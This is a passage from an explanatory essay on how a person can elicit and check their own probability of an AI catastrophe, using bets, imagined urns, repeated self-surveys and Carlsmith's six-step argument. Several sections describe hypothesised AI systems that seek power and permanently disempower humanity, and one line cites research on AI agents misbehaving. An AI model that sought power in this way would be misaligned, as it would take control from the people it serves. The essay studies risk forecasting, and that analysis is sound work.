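She may have no single number to recover. Some theories describe an ambiguity-averse person as holding a range of probabilities and judging each bet by the worst probability for that bet. On that account, her range is exactly 6% to 16%. Schmidt (2019), in *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets*, finds such a range by letting people split a stake between an event and its complement at different odds. People with a single credence should put the whole stake on whichever side the odds favour, but people who judge each bet by its worst probability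 will split the stake over a range of odds. The odds at which they start and stop splitting give the ends of their range of probabilities.

The two-sided test cannot detect a worthless prize. The ticket on no catastrophe is worth 1 − p, since it wins only in a world where the prize has full value. If s is the share of red balls at which Nadia is indifferent to that ticket, then

s = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − k)).

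Adding r and s gives (pk + 1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − k)). The numerator and denominator are equal, so the sum is 1 for every value of k. The table shows four people with a credence of 20%. Ambiguity aversion, where present, lowers both indifference points by a tenth.

| What distorts the answers | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Ambiguity aversion | 18% | 72% | 90% |
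| Prize keeps a tenth of its value | 2.4% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Both | 2.2% | 87.8% | 90% |

The person in the third row passes the test despite being off by a factor of eight. In the last row, rescaling the answers to remove ambiguity aversion would bring the first answer back only to 2.4%.

The test doesn't detect a-insensitivity either. If it pulls 6% up to 14.8%, it also pulls 94% down to 85.2%, and the sum is still 100%. Nadia would have to split the event to detect it. If she gives 3% to a catastrophe before 2045 and 3% to one between then and 2070, the same distortion would turn each into 12.4%, and the two parts would add up to 24.8%, compared with 14.8% for the whole.

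*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (2018) develops separate indexes for aversion and insensitivity that can be used for events other than draws from a laboratory urn. In its experiment, time pressure made people more insensitive but not more averse. Someone who answers an urn question about AI in ten seconds may therefore give a number too close to 50% and still pass the two-sided test. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) extend the method to other sets of events chosen so that a person's unknown beliefs cancel out. The simplest such set is an event and its complement.

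### A prize that keeps its value

To fix the bet, the imagined prize has to arrive before the catastrophe. Sending the winnings to charity, as Critch suggests for people who dislike betting, isn't enough by itself, because a charity can't help anyone after an extinction.

Suppose a clairvoyant already knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070. If Nadia holds the winning ticket, the clairvoyant secretly gives $10,000 today to a charity that treats blindness. The patients will see again this year whether or not the catastrophe happens, so k is close to 1. The gift is secret because if Nadia learned that her catastrophe ticket had won, she would also learn that the catastrophe was coming, and she might prefer not to know.

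This removes most of the problem with the prize, but it makes the bet entirely imaginary. It doesn't address ambiguity aversion, so she should still bet on both sides.

Economists have studied how well imaginary choices predict real ones mostly with ordinary gambles. In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became much more cautious as real prizes grew, but hardly more cautious when the larger prizes were hypothetical. So people don't always foresee how they would act with real money. This error should do little harm here, since attitudes to risk cancel out when both tickets offer the same prize. It is less clear whether people can imagine a prize that doesn't lose its value, or will think hard when nothing is at stake. Nobody can check this by comparing their answers with a real bet on extinction.

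### Money now, repayment if the world survives

A prepaid bet uses real money but requires no payment after a catastrophe. The person who expects the world to survive pays the pessimist now. If the world survives, the pessimist pays back a larger amount.

Caplan (2017), an economist who had never lost a public bet, bet Yudkowsky that AI that humans had failed to align would not end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan is right. The world doesn't count as ended while biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. Heirs inherit both the debt and the right to collect it. If the world appears intact, Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that everyone lives in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

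The bet's terms cover only some existential catastrophes. If AI systems took permanent control but left people alive, Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan $200, even though he would have lost the future he cares about.

No money changes hands after a catastrophe, so k drops out. But the bet is also a loan. Let D be what a dollar would grow to, after inflation, if invested until the repayment date. A pessimist who cares only about the money breaks even when the expected repayment equals what the $100 could have earned. For a bet that repays double,

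2 × (1 − p) = D, so p = 1 − D/2.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, a campaigner against advanced AI. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date in 2030. A bet that doubles the money in under four years is much more informative than one that doubles it in thirteen.

| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even credence, 13 years | Break-even credence, 4 years |
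|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. If they rose that high, he could double his money without betting on anything.

The bet's terms are also a poor guide to Yudkowsky's credence. He explained under Caplan's post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and had jokingly imagined using Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. Other readers called it a loan with publicity attached, thought the main uncertainty was whether anybody would remember to settle in 2030, or said the sums were trivial compared with either man's income.

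People can have reasons to accept a bigger bet that are separate from their credence. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist, who puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Paying up front addresses the objection that a pessimist would have too little time to enjoy the money. But if Colbourn thinks €10,000 of campaigning today does more good than €20,000 could do in 2028, he should accept the bet even if his credence is well below the break-even figure.

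Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who borrows heavily to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they would if they believed what they say. This has some force against someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but much less against someone who puts the chance at 20% and so expects an 80% chance of having to repay. Over four years, that estimate justifies paying at most about 5.7% a year more to borrow than she otherwise would, and many personal loans cost more than that.

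Prepaid bets are close to useless when the credence is small and the date is distant. Suppose Nadia borrows $100 until 2070, 44 years from now, and expects real interest of 2%. With a 6% credence that AI will end the world by then, she should be willing to repay up to $254 if it survives. The same repayment would imply a credence of 10% if she actually expected 1.9% interest, and 2% if she expected 2.1%. No one can forecast interest rates over four decades to within a tenth of a percentage point, yet a difference that small shifts the implied credence by about four percentage points, which is most of her 6%. Her grandchildren might also have to pay the debt.

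### An urn with a fatal red ball

The last repair removes the prize. Nadia chooses between facing AI and drawing once from an imaginary urn in which a red ball itself causes the catastrophe. A black ball means the world carries on without advanced AI. The more red balls she would accept rather than face AI, the more dangerous she apparently thinks AI is.

The catastrophe is equally bad on both sides, so it no longer matters what money would be worth afterwards. Unfortunately, survival is not equally good on both sides. Let a catastrophe be worth 0 and survival without advanced AI be worth 1. Let survival with it be worth 1 + b, where b stands for cured diseases, new wealth and whatever else Nadia hopes for. If q is the share of red balls, the urn is worth 1 − q and facing AI is worth (1 − p)(1 + b). She is indifferent when

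q = p − b(1 − p).

If she thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster and AI would bring no benefits, she accepts up to 20 red balls in 100. If AI's benefits would make survival 10% better, she accepts only 12. If they would make it 25% better, she is indifferent between AI and an urn with no red balls. Her answer of 0% would then mean that she thinks the gamble is worth taking, even though she still sees a 20% chance of disaster.

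Carlsmith gives reasons to expect people to weigh benefits heavily in real decisions. They might deploy a dangerous system for profit or power, to cure diseases, or to keep up with a rival, and some might knowingly accept a modest risk of their own death for a large enough benefit. He compares the situation to breeding chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines. During a severe pandemic, even people who suspected the chimpanzees might one day seize power would be under strong pressure to use them. An observer could tell from that choice that they wanted the vaccine, but could tell very little about how likely they thought a revolt was.

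Dread also lowers Nadia's answer. Reaching into an urn that might kill everyone feels like murder, while facing AI can feel like letting events unfold. A red ball would also bring the catastrophe today, whereas with AI she might live for decades first. If these differences lower the value of the urn by d, then q = p − b(1 − p) − d. With a credence p of 20%, benefits b of 0.1 and a dread d of 0.05, she accepts 7 red balls.

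A better version of the question removes both distortions. Advanced AI arrives with the same benefits in each of two worlds. In the first, AI is as dangerous as it really is. In the second, AI is perfectly safe, but at some unannounced moment before 2070 a machine draws a ball from an urn, and a red ball causes the same catastrophe that AI would have caused. Nadia only has to say which world she would rather live in.

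Ambiguity aversion now pushes her answer up instead of down. When she bet *on* a catastrophe, her dislike of unknown chances made the ticket less attractive, so her answer was too low. Here it makes the real AI less attractive than the machine, so she tolerates more red balls and her answer is too high. Kocher and colleagues report that earlier experiments on unlikely losses found ambiguity aversion, but that some found ambiguity seeking, so the direction of the error is only a reasonable guess. If Nadia is ambiguity averse, her answers to the clairvoyant's prize and the machine's urn should fall on opposite sides of her credence. Answers of 6% and 14%, for example, would suggest that it lies between them.

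## What can you learn by asking yourself the same question many times?

Nadia made all her choices between tickets and urns on a single day. On a different day she might have been indifferent at 3 red balls, or at 15. She can find out with a self-survey, by asking herself the same question on many occasions and recording every answer. The average shows what she usually thinks and the spread shows how much her number depends on the day, but neither shows whether what she usually thinks is right.

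### One person, different days

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI shows how one person's estimate can vary. He reached his original figure of about 5% by assigning probabilities to six premises and multiplying them. In a footnote, he added that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations were salient to him at the time. When he deliberately chose low or high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. The narrower range shows how much his estimate changed without his trying to change it, though he gave that range as an impression and didn't list dated answers.

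Christiano wrote in 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Carlsmith's swing from 1% to 10% covers fewer percentage points (9 rather than 33), but it multiplies the odds by 11, while going from 33% to 66% multiplies them by about 4. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), are therefore a better measure of swings in small probabilities. On that scale Christiano's answers span 1.4 and Carlsmith's 2.4.

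Katja Grace, one of the researchers behind the 2023 survey of AI experts, put her overall probability of doom at 19% in the talk *Will AI end everything?* (2023). She had arrived at that figure that morning and warned the audience that she might change it the next day.

No one seems to have published a series of their own repeated p(doom) estimates with the median and variance. A reader of Christiano's post suggested that he do something similar by reporting the mean and usual range of his answers instead of that day's number.

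People, including experts, can also disagree with themselves about cases that haven't changed. These reversals are easy to miss because a person's overall accuracy can stay the same. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, describe an earlier experiment in which ordinary participants judged whether each of the same 200 pairs of photographs showed one person or two, on three consecutive days. They were right about 90% of the time each day, but right on all three days for only 75% to 80% of the pairs, so their mistakes partly differed from day to day. Taking the majority of each participant's three answers would remove many of those mistakes.

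### Does it help to average your own guesses?

To see when averaging works, we can split every answer into three parts:

answer = truth + lasting bias + passing noise.

For an AI catastrophe, "truth" means the probability that the available evidence really supports, assuming there is one. The lasting bias is the error Nadia makes every time, perhaps because most of the people she reads are pessimists. The passing noise comes from whatever differs between occasions, such as her mood or the last article she saw. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent from one answer to the next, the average of n answers has an expected squared error of

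bias² + σ²/n.

With enough answers the second term all but vanishes. The first doesn't change however often she asks.

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) gives the mean squared errors.

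| When people guessed again | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |

Averaging the two guesses gave an error 8% smaller than that of the first guess in the immediate group and 18% smaller in the delayed group. The second guesses were worse than the first, so people hadn't looked up the answers in between. Averaging helped because the errors in the two guesses differed enough to partly cancel out.

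The immediate benefit is small, and two later attempts to repeat the experiment found even smaller ones, about 4% and 2%. The 2% came from an unpublished study and wasn't statistically significant. Steegen and colleagues then registered their methods in advance, ran a larger replication, and found that averaging helped both immediately and after three weeks. Later authors disagree about whether this replication also confirmed that waiting makes averaging more useful.

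The Dutch chain Holland Casino unintentionally provided a far bigger test. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, its visitors could guess how many small objects filled a container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. Many people guessed repeatedly. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed all 1.2 million guesses. In all three years, the average of a player's first two guesses was more accurate than either one. When players entered both guesses at the same moment, averaging them reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% compared with a typical single guess. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%. Players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

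Carragher and Hancock found no extra benefit from waiting. Their participants judged the same pairs of faces three times, either in one session or over three weeks. The average of three answers beat a single answer by about the same amount in both experiments. This may be because nobody can remember 80 judgments about strangers' faces, so even answers given in one session are fairly independent. A p(doom) is more like a guess at the casino, because it is one number and easy to remember.

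The casino data also show how little you can gain by averaging your own guesses. Leaving aside errors that all players shared, the variance of players' lasting biases was about twice the variance of their noise. The table, which also excludes shared errors, shows how much squared error would remain after averaging, as a share of the squared error in one guess.

| Guesses averaged | All from one person | Each from a different person |
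|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 50% |
| 12 | 69% | 8% |
| No limit | 67% | 0% |

Two people guessing once each would do better than one person guessing an unlimited number of times. If a player left very long gaps between guesses, more of the error would count as noise, and unlimited guesses would leave only 50% to 57% of the error, which is nearly as good as adding a second person. Carragher and Hancock also found that combining different people's answers helped more than combining several answers from one person.

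Even averaging a crowd's guesses can't cancel an error that most of its members make. In 2015, people made more than 400,000 guesses at the number of casino chips in a container. It held 22,186, and the geometric mean of the guesses was 86% too high.

### Arguing with your first answer

Waiting is slow, so some researchers have tried to get a different second guess straight away. In Herzog and Hertwig's *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), 101 students in Basel guessed the dates of 40 historical events. Half then simply guessed again. The others had to assume that their first guess was "off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make another guess on that basis.

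This second guess can help even if it is worse than the first. Suppose an event happened in 1700 and the first guess is 1710. Any second guess between 1670 and 1710 brings the average closer to the truth, so an error in the opposite direction can be up to three times as large as the first error and still help. A second guess later than 1710 moves the average further from the truth.

Averaging two guesses improved on the first by 4.1% for students who argued with themselves, and by 0.3% for those who only repeated the task. Averaging the first guess with another student's would have improved it by 7.1%. About a quarter of the students told to argue with themselves became less accurate.

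*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a critique of this experiment, disputes that the instructions caused the difference between the groups. Herzog and Hertwig scored each student by the median gain across the 40 questions. Anyone who gave the same date twice on more than half of them therefore scored zero, however much they gained on the rest, and students without special instructions had less reason to change their answers. According to *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, the difference disappears under measures that don't depend on how often people repeat an answer.

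The dispute is about the instructions, not averaging itself, for which Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight papers going back to 1932. Arguing with her first answer would take Nadia a few minutes and might help. She should record both answers but count them as one occasion, because she gave them on the same day and in the same mood.

### Setting up a self-survey

Nobody seems to have tested a complete self-survey about a catastrophe, so anyone designing one has to rely on these experiments and common sense.

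Nadia first writes down her question, including the date of 2070 and what counts as an existential catastrophe, and never changes the wording. Different wordings changed Ruth's answers by a factor of six. If Nadia discovers halfway through that her wording is ambiguous, she should start a second series rather than revise the first.

She then has a computer pick one random day and hour in each of the next twelve months. If she answered whenever the subject came to mind, she would mostly answer after alarming news. A fixed time such as Monday morning would be better, but her Monday mood would become part of the lasting bias. She also needs gaps of several weeks, because answers on twelve consecutive days would share much of the same temporary error. At the casino, the part of the error that two guesses shared only because they were close in time halved about every eight days, so less than a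 tenth of it would be left after a month.

Nadia must not see her earlier answers. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that delay helps because people forget their first estimate and the knowledge they based it on. If she can see last month's 6% when she answers, she will probably type something close to 6% again. She could send each answer to a friend who keeps the list until the year is over.

Using more than one format would help Nadia notice if the format itself affects her answers, which she would miss by repeating the question only in percentages. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format, the public's answers about extinction fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. Nadia could answer in percentages on some dates and as "1 in X", or with an urn, on others. She should summarise the two series separately. With twelve answers in each and as much day-to-day noise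 as in the example below, she could detect a format effect that doubled her odds, but not one much smaller.

Carlsmith tried something similar within his report. He restated his argument with three premises instead of six, and again in terms of avoiding a catastrophe, and got about 5% every time. But he already knew his first result and had tried to make his probabilities consistent. He also said he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so he didn't expect the exercise to remove much bias. The agreement would be stronger evidence if he had answered each version months apart without looking at his earlier answers.

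Finally, Nadia keeps every answer, including those that embarrass her a week later, and notes what she had been reading and which argument seemed most important. She can later use these notes to check whether her high answers all came after conversations with the same colleague.

### Twelve answers

Suppose Nadia gives these answers over a year, sorted from lowest to highest: 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 30%.

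The median of her twelve answers is 7%, halfway between the two middle ones, and the mean is 9.75%. She can also take the geometric mean of odds by converting every answer to log-odds, averaging those, and converting the result back. Her 2% becomes ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 and her 30% becomes −0.85. The average of all twelve is −2.52, which corresponds to odds of 0.080, or a probability of about 7.4%.

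The three summaries react very differently to extreme answers.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original twelve | 7% | 9.75% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% instead of 2% | 7% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 90% instead of 30% | 7% | 14.75% | 9.4% |
| Without the 30% | 6% | 7.9% | 6.4% |

The last row shows why she shouldn't discard her 30% answer as the product of a bad day. Doing so would lower every summary and make her opinions look steadier than they are.

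The median is the best choice if she wants to report her typical answer. It hardly depends on whether her most extreme answer was 30% or 90%, and she can still use it if she once answered 0%, for which the log-odds are minus infinity. But it ignores how far away the other answers are, so with only twelve of them it can be imprecise.

If her answers vary because of passing noise that is as likely to double her odds as to halve them, the geometric mean of odds fits best. The arithmetic mean would be too high, since doubling 10% adds about 10 percentage points and halving it subtracts only 5. In the casino guesses, which are an extreme case, the arithmetic mean was at least 346% too high in every year, while the geometric mean was between 32% too low and 86% too high. The two means will usually be closer together for p(doom), because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while guesses about a container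 have no upper limit.

The ordinary mean is right when the answers reflect different views that might each be true. Suppose Nadia says 3% on days when she is convinced that AI systems will be easy to control, and 30% on days when she is convinced that they will be hard to control. If she thinks on reflection that the two views are equally likely to be correct, her credence should be 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 30% = 16.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give about 10%, which is too low, because a 30% risk in half the cases already contributes 15 percentage points. Her notes can help her decide whether she has been switching between two such views or just having good and bad days.

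### What the interval contains

The standard deviation of Nadia's answers in log-odds is about 0.9, so on a typical day her odds differ from her usual odds by a factor of about 2.5. Roughly two-thirds of her answers should lie between 3% and 17%. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 10% would reflect about the same amount of noise if it covered the answers on four days out of five.

She estimates how precisely she knows her average by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of answers, which gives a standard error of 0.9 ÷ √12 = 0.26. The range within two standard errors of −2.52, converted back to probabilities, is an approximate 95% interval of 4.5% to 12%. This assumes that the answers are independent and that her underlying opinion stayed the same all year. If the answers rose steadily from 2% in January to 30% in December, she has changed her mind, and the average doesn't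 describe her current opinion.

This interval, 4.5% to 12%, estimates the average Nadia would approach if she went on answering forever. That average, which we can call her settled opinion, is the truth plus her lasting bias, so the interval doesn't show that the risk itself is probably between 4.5% and 12%. Suppose a more pessimistic colleague runs the same survey with the same spread and averages 40%, with an interval of 28% to 53%. Both have done everything correctly, and each has probably located their own settled opinion, yet the true risk can't lie in both intervals.

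If Nadia somehow collected 1,200 independent answers, her interval would shrink to between 7.1% and 7.8%. She would have learned nothing more about AI, but it would be even more tempting to read the narrower interval as if she had.

Nadia could use the casino's figures to estimate roughly how far the truth might be from her settled opinion. With very long gaps between guesses, the variance of players' lasting biases was between 1 and 1.33 times the variance of their noise. If the upper figure held for Nadia, and she had no other information about the risk, her 95% range for the truth would run from about 1% to 40%. That range may be too narrow, because players at the casino all looked at the same container, and van Dolder and van den Assem point out that many other settings have additional sources of lasting bias. The range also omits any error that Nadia shares with most people who think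 about AI.

Another year of answers would reduce the noise further, but her twelve answers have already removed most of it. If she resembles the players who guessed at their usual intervals, noise was only about a third of the uncertainty in a single answer. She could probably do more to correct her 7.4% by getting the opinion of somebody who learned about AI from different people and different books.

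## How can numbers that cannot be scored be checked against one another?

No one can score Nadia's 7.4%, but she can compare it with her other numbers. It should agree with the answer she gets by breaking the question into parts, and it should change over the years only in ways that new evidence could explain. She could pass every such check and still be badly wrong about AI. But if two of her answers contradict each other, at least one is mistaken, and she can find that out without waiting until 2070.

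### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith arrived at his original 5% by splitting one route to catastrophe into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had come true.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a bearable cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
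| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. They permanently disempower roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a step.

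Carlsmith put step 4 as high as 65% because the estimate assumes steps 2 and 3, and so a world where people build dangerous systems and are tempted to use them. Someone who judged step 4 on its own would probably give a much lower number, and multiplying it by the probabilities of the earlier steps would count the same doubts twice.

He gave different reasons for his two 40% answers. On step 3, he expected perfectly safe systems to be very hard to build, but was unsure how hard it would be to build ones that behave well in the situations they actually meet. On step 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of the whole world.

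Small disagreements about the steps multiply into a large disagreement about the total. Halving all six probabilities divides the product by 64 and leaves less than 0.1%, roughly the low end of the range Carlsmith gave when he discussed the draft in 2021. Raising the first five to 84% and leaving the sixth at 95% gives 40%, the high end of that range. In May 2022 he announced that his total had risen above 10%, but he left the six probabilities in the report unchanged. Raising each of the first five by a seventh of its value would be enough to bring the product above 10%.

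We can also check the six steps, without waiting for the future, against a shorter version that Carlsmith tried. It has three steps: such systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.55%. But the shorter version leaves out the condition about strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and others. Its probability therefore can't be lower than the longer version's 5.1%, yet 4.55% is lower. The contradiction is tiny, and raising the last step from 20% to 23% would remove it. Carlsmith rounded both products to 5% and said that small differences were in the noise.

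### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

The best-known dispute about these numbers took place in the comments under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% estimate meant being 95% sure there would be no such disaster by 2070, which struck him as "an awful lot of confidence". The world already looked to him to be heading for catastrophe unless something surprising intervened. He asked what a world with plain danger would look like, if present evidence couldn't get Carlsmith above 6%.

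Bensinger suspected that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps gave too low an answer. Yudkowsky had described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so each added step lowers the product whether or not the conclusion is false. If six steps each deserve 95%, the product is 74%. A cautious person who gives each step 80% gets 26%. If two of the steps are each split in two and she gives all eight 80%, she gets 17%.

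Nate Soares, who led MIRI, also called the total "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He and another reviewer objected that the report lists what must go wrong, when it would be as natural to list what must go right. With a list of what must go right, a person who avoids extreme numbers can end up with a high p(doom) instead of a low one. If survival takes five successes and the person gives each 85%, survival comes out at 44% and catastrophe at 56%.

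Carlsmith accepted part of this, warning in his report that people may fail to imagine the earlier steps as true and that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps failed. But he doubted that such exceptions made up more than half of the risk, so allowing for them would at most double his 5%. He also argued that refusing to split a claim is risky too, because people can overlook how many things have to happen in a single vivid story. And he expected that most critics who objected to multiplying his six probabilities would really disagree with the probabilities themselves.

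He found Bensinger's appeal to confidence even weaker, because a sound method can give a low probability to something that then happens. If 99 of Bob's last 100 predictions were wrong, we should put a low probability on his next one, even though the world would look exactly the same today if Bob were about to be right.

Christiano made a more basic objection to Bensinger's claim that 5% and 95% are equally bold predictions. He denied that "happens" and "doesn't happen" are symmetrical for a specific event, because most events as specific as people building an AI that outmanoeuvres and permanently disempowers them never occur. We take this one seriously only because there is an argument for it, so its probability has to come from that argument. The argument holds only if people can build such a system by the date, they choose to build it, and it disempowers them although nearly everyone has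 a reason to prevent that.

Christiano seems right about this, but that doesn't justify the 5%. He added that some of the steps may be very likely and that the steps may share a cause. Suppose that success at each of four hurdles depends mostly on how hard people are trying. Someone who gives each hurdle 50% and treats them as independent gets about 6% for clearing all four. If effort alone decides all four, the right answer is near 50%. Conditional probabilities can account for this, but only if the person raises the estimate for each hurdle enough to reflect success at the earlier ones.

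Another participant answered Bensinger's challenge by listing what we might have seen if doom were likely. If humans were hopeless at coordinating, for example, there would have been a nuclear war since 1945 and aeroplanes would crash far more often. Gregory Lewis, who had forecasting experience, reported that good forecasters often split questions into steps, though he had never used more than about four himself. He thought splitting helps with geopolitical questions because people tend to overestimate the chance that anything happens. That is a reason to trust the method on questions about wars and elections, but no results yet show whether people make the same error about AI.

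### Comparing the steps with a direct answer

Someone who doubts an estimate she reached by multiplying probabilities can also estimate the overall probability directly and compare the two numbers. Groups can do this too, but they can easily misread the result.

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects probabilities and objections from about a dozen readers of Carlsmith's report, and has included reviews by superforecasters since October 2023. To check such forecasts for consistency, each person's answer to the whole question has to be compared with the product of that same person's answers to the steps. Comparing the panel's medians instead can show a gap even when every member is consistent. Suppose three forecasters judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 90% and 10%, another 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. If they are consistent, their answers to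 the whole question are 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each step is 50%, and the product of those medians is 25%, almost three times as high.

Superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament allow a rougher check. They put human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and more than four times as high on the supposition that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. Now

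P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction | AGI by 2070),

so anyone who held both views had to give AGI by 2070 less than a 25% chance. The group's medians needn't obey this rule, for the reason just given. An individual's answers must. After the progress since 2022, a ceiling of 25% looks very hard to defend, and a superforecaster who has given it up can't keep both of the other numbers.

### Eleven claims and three totals

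Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published a p(doom) of 2.76% in June 2025, changed it to 3.38% within two weeks, and in August 2026 explained why it had become 17.42%. He showed his working each time, so anyone can check it.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) uses a list of eleven claims that a person might make against doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "superalignment is a tractable problem". Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, collected the claims. Robins gives his probability that each is true, except that he merges two claims and puts no number on one.

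| | From the claims | Adjustment | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 30.6% | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 2.76% |
| Later that month | 37.5% | the same | 3.38% |
| August 2026 | 42.2% | 60% weight on superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.42% |

Robins allows several routes to doom, so the claims don't form a chain like Carlsmith's, and his total is 42.2%. If doom required every claim to be false, the 2026 probabilities would multiply to 6.6%. In about 33% of his futures, a hostile superintelligence appears, nobody stops it and it doesn't spare us. The remaining 9% comes from futures in which AI does not turn against people but things go badly anyway, which he thinks happens one time in five. Shapira warned him during their 2025 debate, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, that multiplying the probabilities was only a rough approximation and that the claims were not independent.

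Robins made his first revision because of an Anthropic paper on misbehaviour in AI agents. After reading it, he lowered from 50% to 25% his probability that AI won't try to conquer the universe.

The adjustments changed the total far more. Before he started, Robins believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and the number he got from the claims seemed much too high to him. He therefore multiplied it by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem to be either. But Bayes factors apply to odds, and Robins multiplied probabilities. His three factors come to 0.09, so his method would have given 9% even if the claims had made doom certain. Applied to odds, the same factors turn 30.6% into 3.8% and 37.5% into 5.1%.

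He did not notice this slip, but he dropped most of the adjustment a year later for other reasons. He now thinks that failed prophecies by religious sects are a poor comparison for warnings from leading scientists, and that he was naive to assume officials would have spoken up. Shapira had already persuaded him to raise his estimate to 8% during the 2025 debate.

For superforecasters, Robins switched to a weighted average, 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%. He calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary and mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging log-odds with the same weights gives 4.9%, so the choice of scale matters more than anything he learned about AI in a year. The superforecasters' 0.88% is also for a different question, whether AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

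Robins's estimate rose from 3.38% in 2025 to 17.42%. If he had used his new formula in 2025, he would have published about 15.5%, so about 12 of the 14 points came from the formula and 2 from his new views about the claims. He also says that the formula accounts for most of the rise. A reader who saw only the two estimates would think that very bad news had caused it.

### No expected change

When a number does change because of news, a consistent person couldn't have told in advance which way it would move on average. Suppose Nadia will learn one of several things next year, e₁, e₂ and so on. Her credence today in a catastrophe A must be

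P(A) = P(e₁) × P(A | e₁) + P(e₂) × P(A | e₂) + …

If she responds to the news as she now thinks she should, P(A | e₁) is the credence she will have after learning e₁. The right-hand side is therefore the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely each one is. This average equals her credence today, so the expected change is zero.

This doesn't mean that a rise and a fall are equally likely. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith imagined somebody waiting for GPT-6, which was then far off. She thinks it 80% likely that the model will be frighteningly clever, in which case she will put doom at 50%. Otherwise she will put it at 10%. Her credence now should be

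0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

She will probably become more worried, but the likely rise is only 8 points and the unlikely fall is 32. These balance on average, because 0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32. If she says 20% today while expecting all this, she has contradicted herself.

Carlsmith's six steps follow the same pattern. If he learned only that the first step had come true, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. It would rise to 9.9% after the second step and 24.7% after the third. He therefore has a 65% chance of growing more worried for a while and a 35% chance of seeing his estimate drop to nearly zero.

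There is a limit to how much growing worry anyone can expect. Let p be Nadia's credence today and q the chance that it ever reaches x times p. At the moment she first gets there, the catastrophe has a probability of at least xp by her own lights. So

p ≥ q × xp, and therefore q ≤ 1/x.

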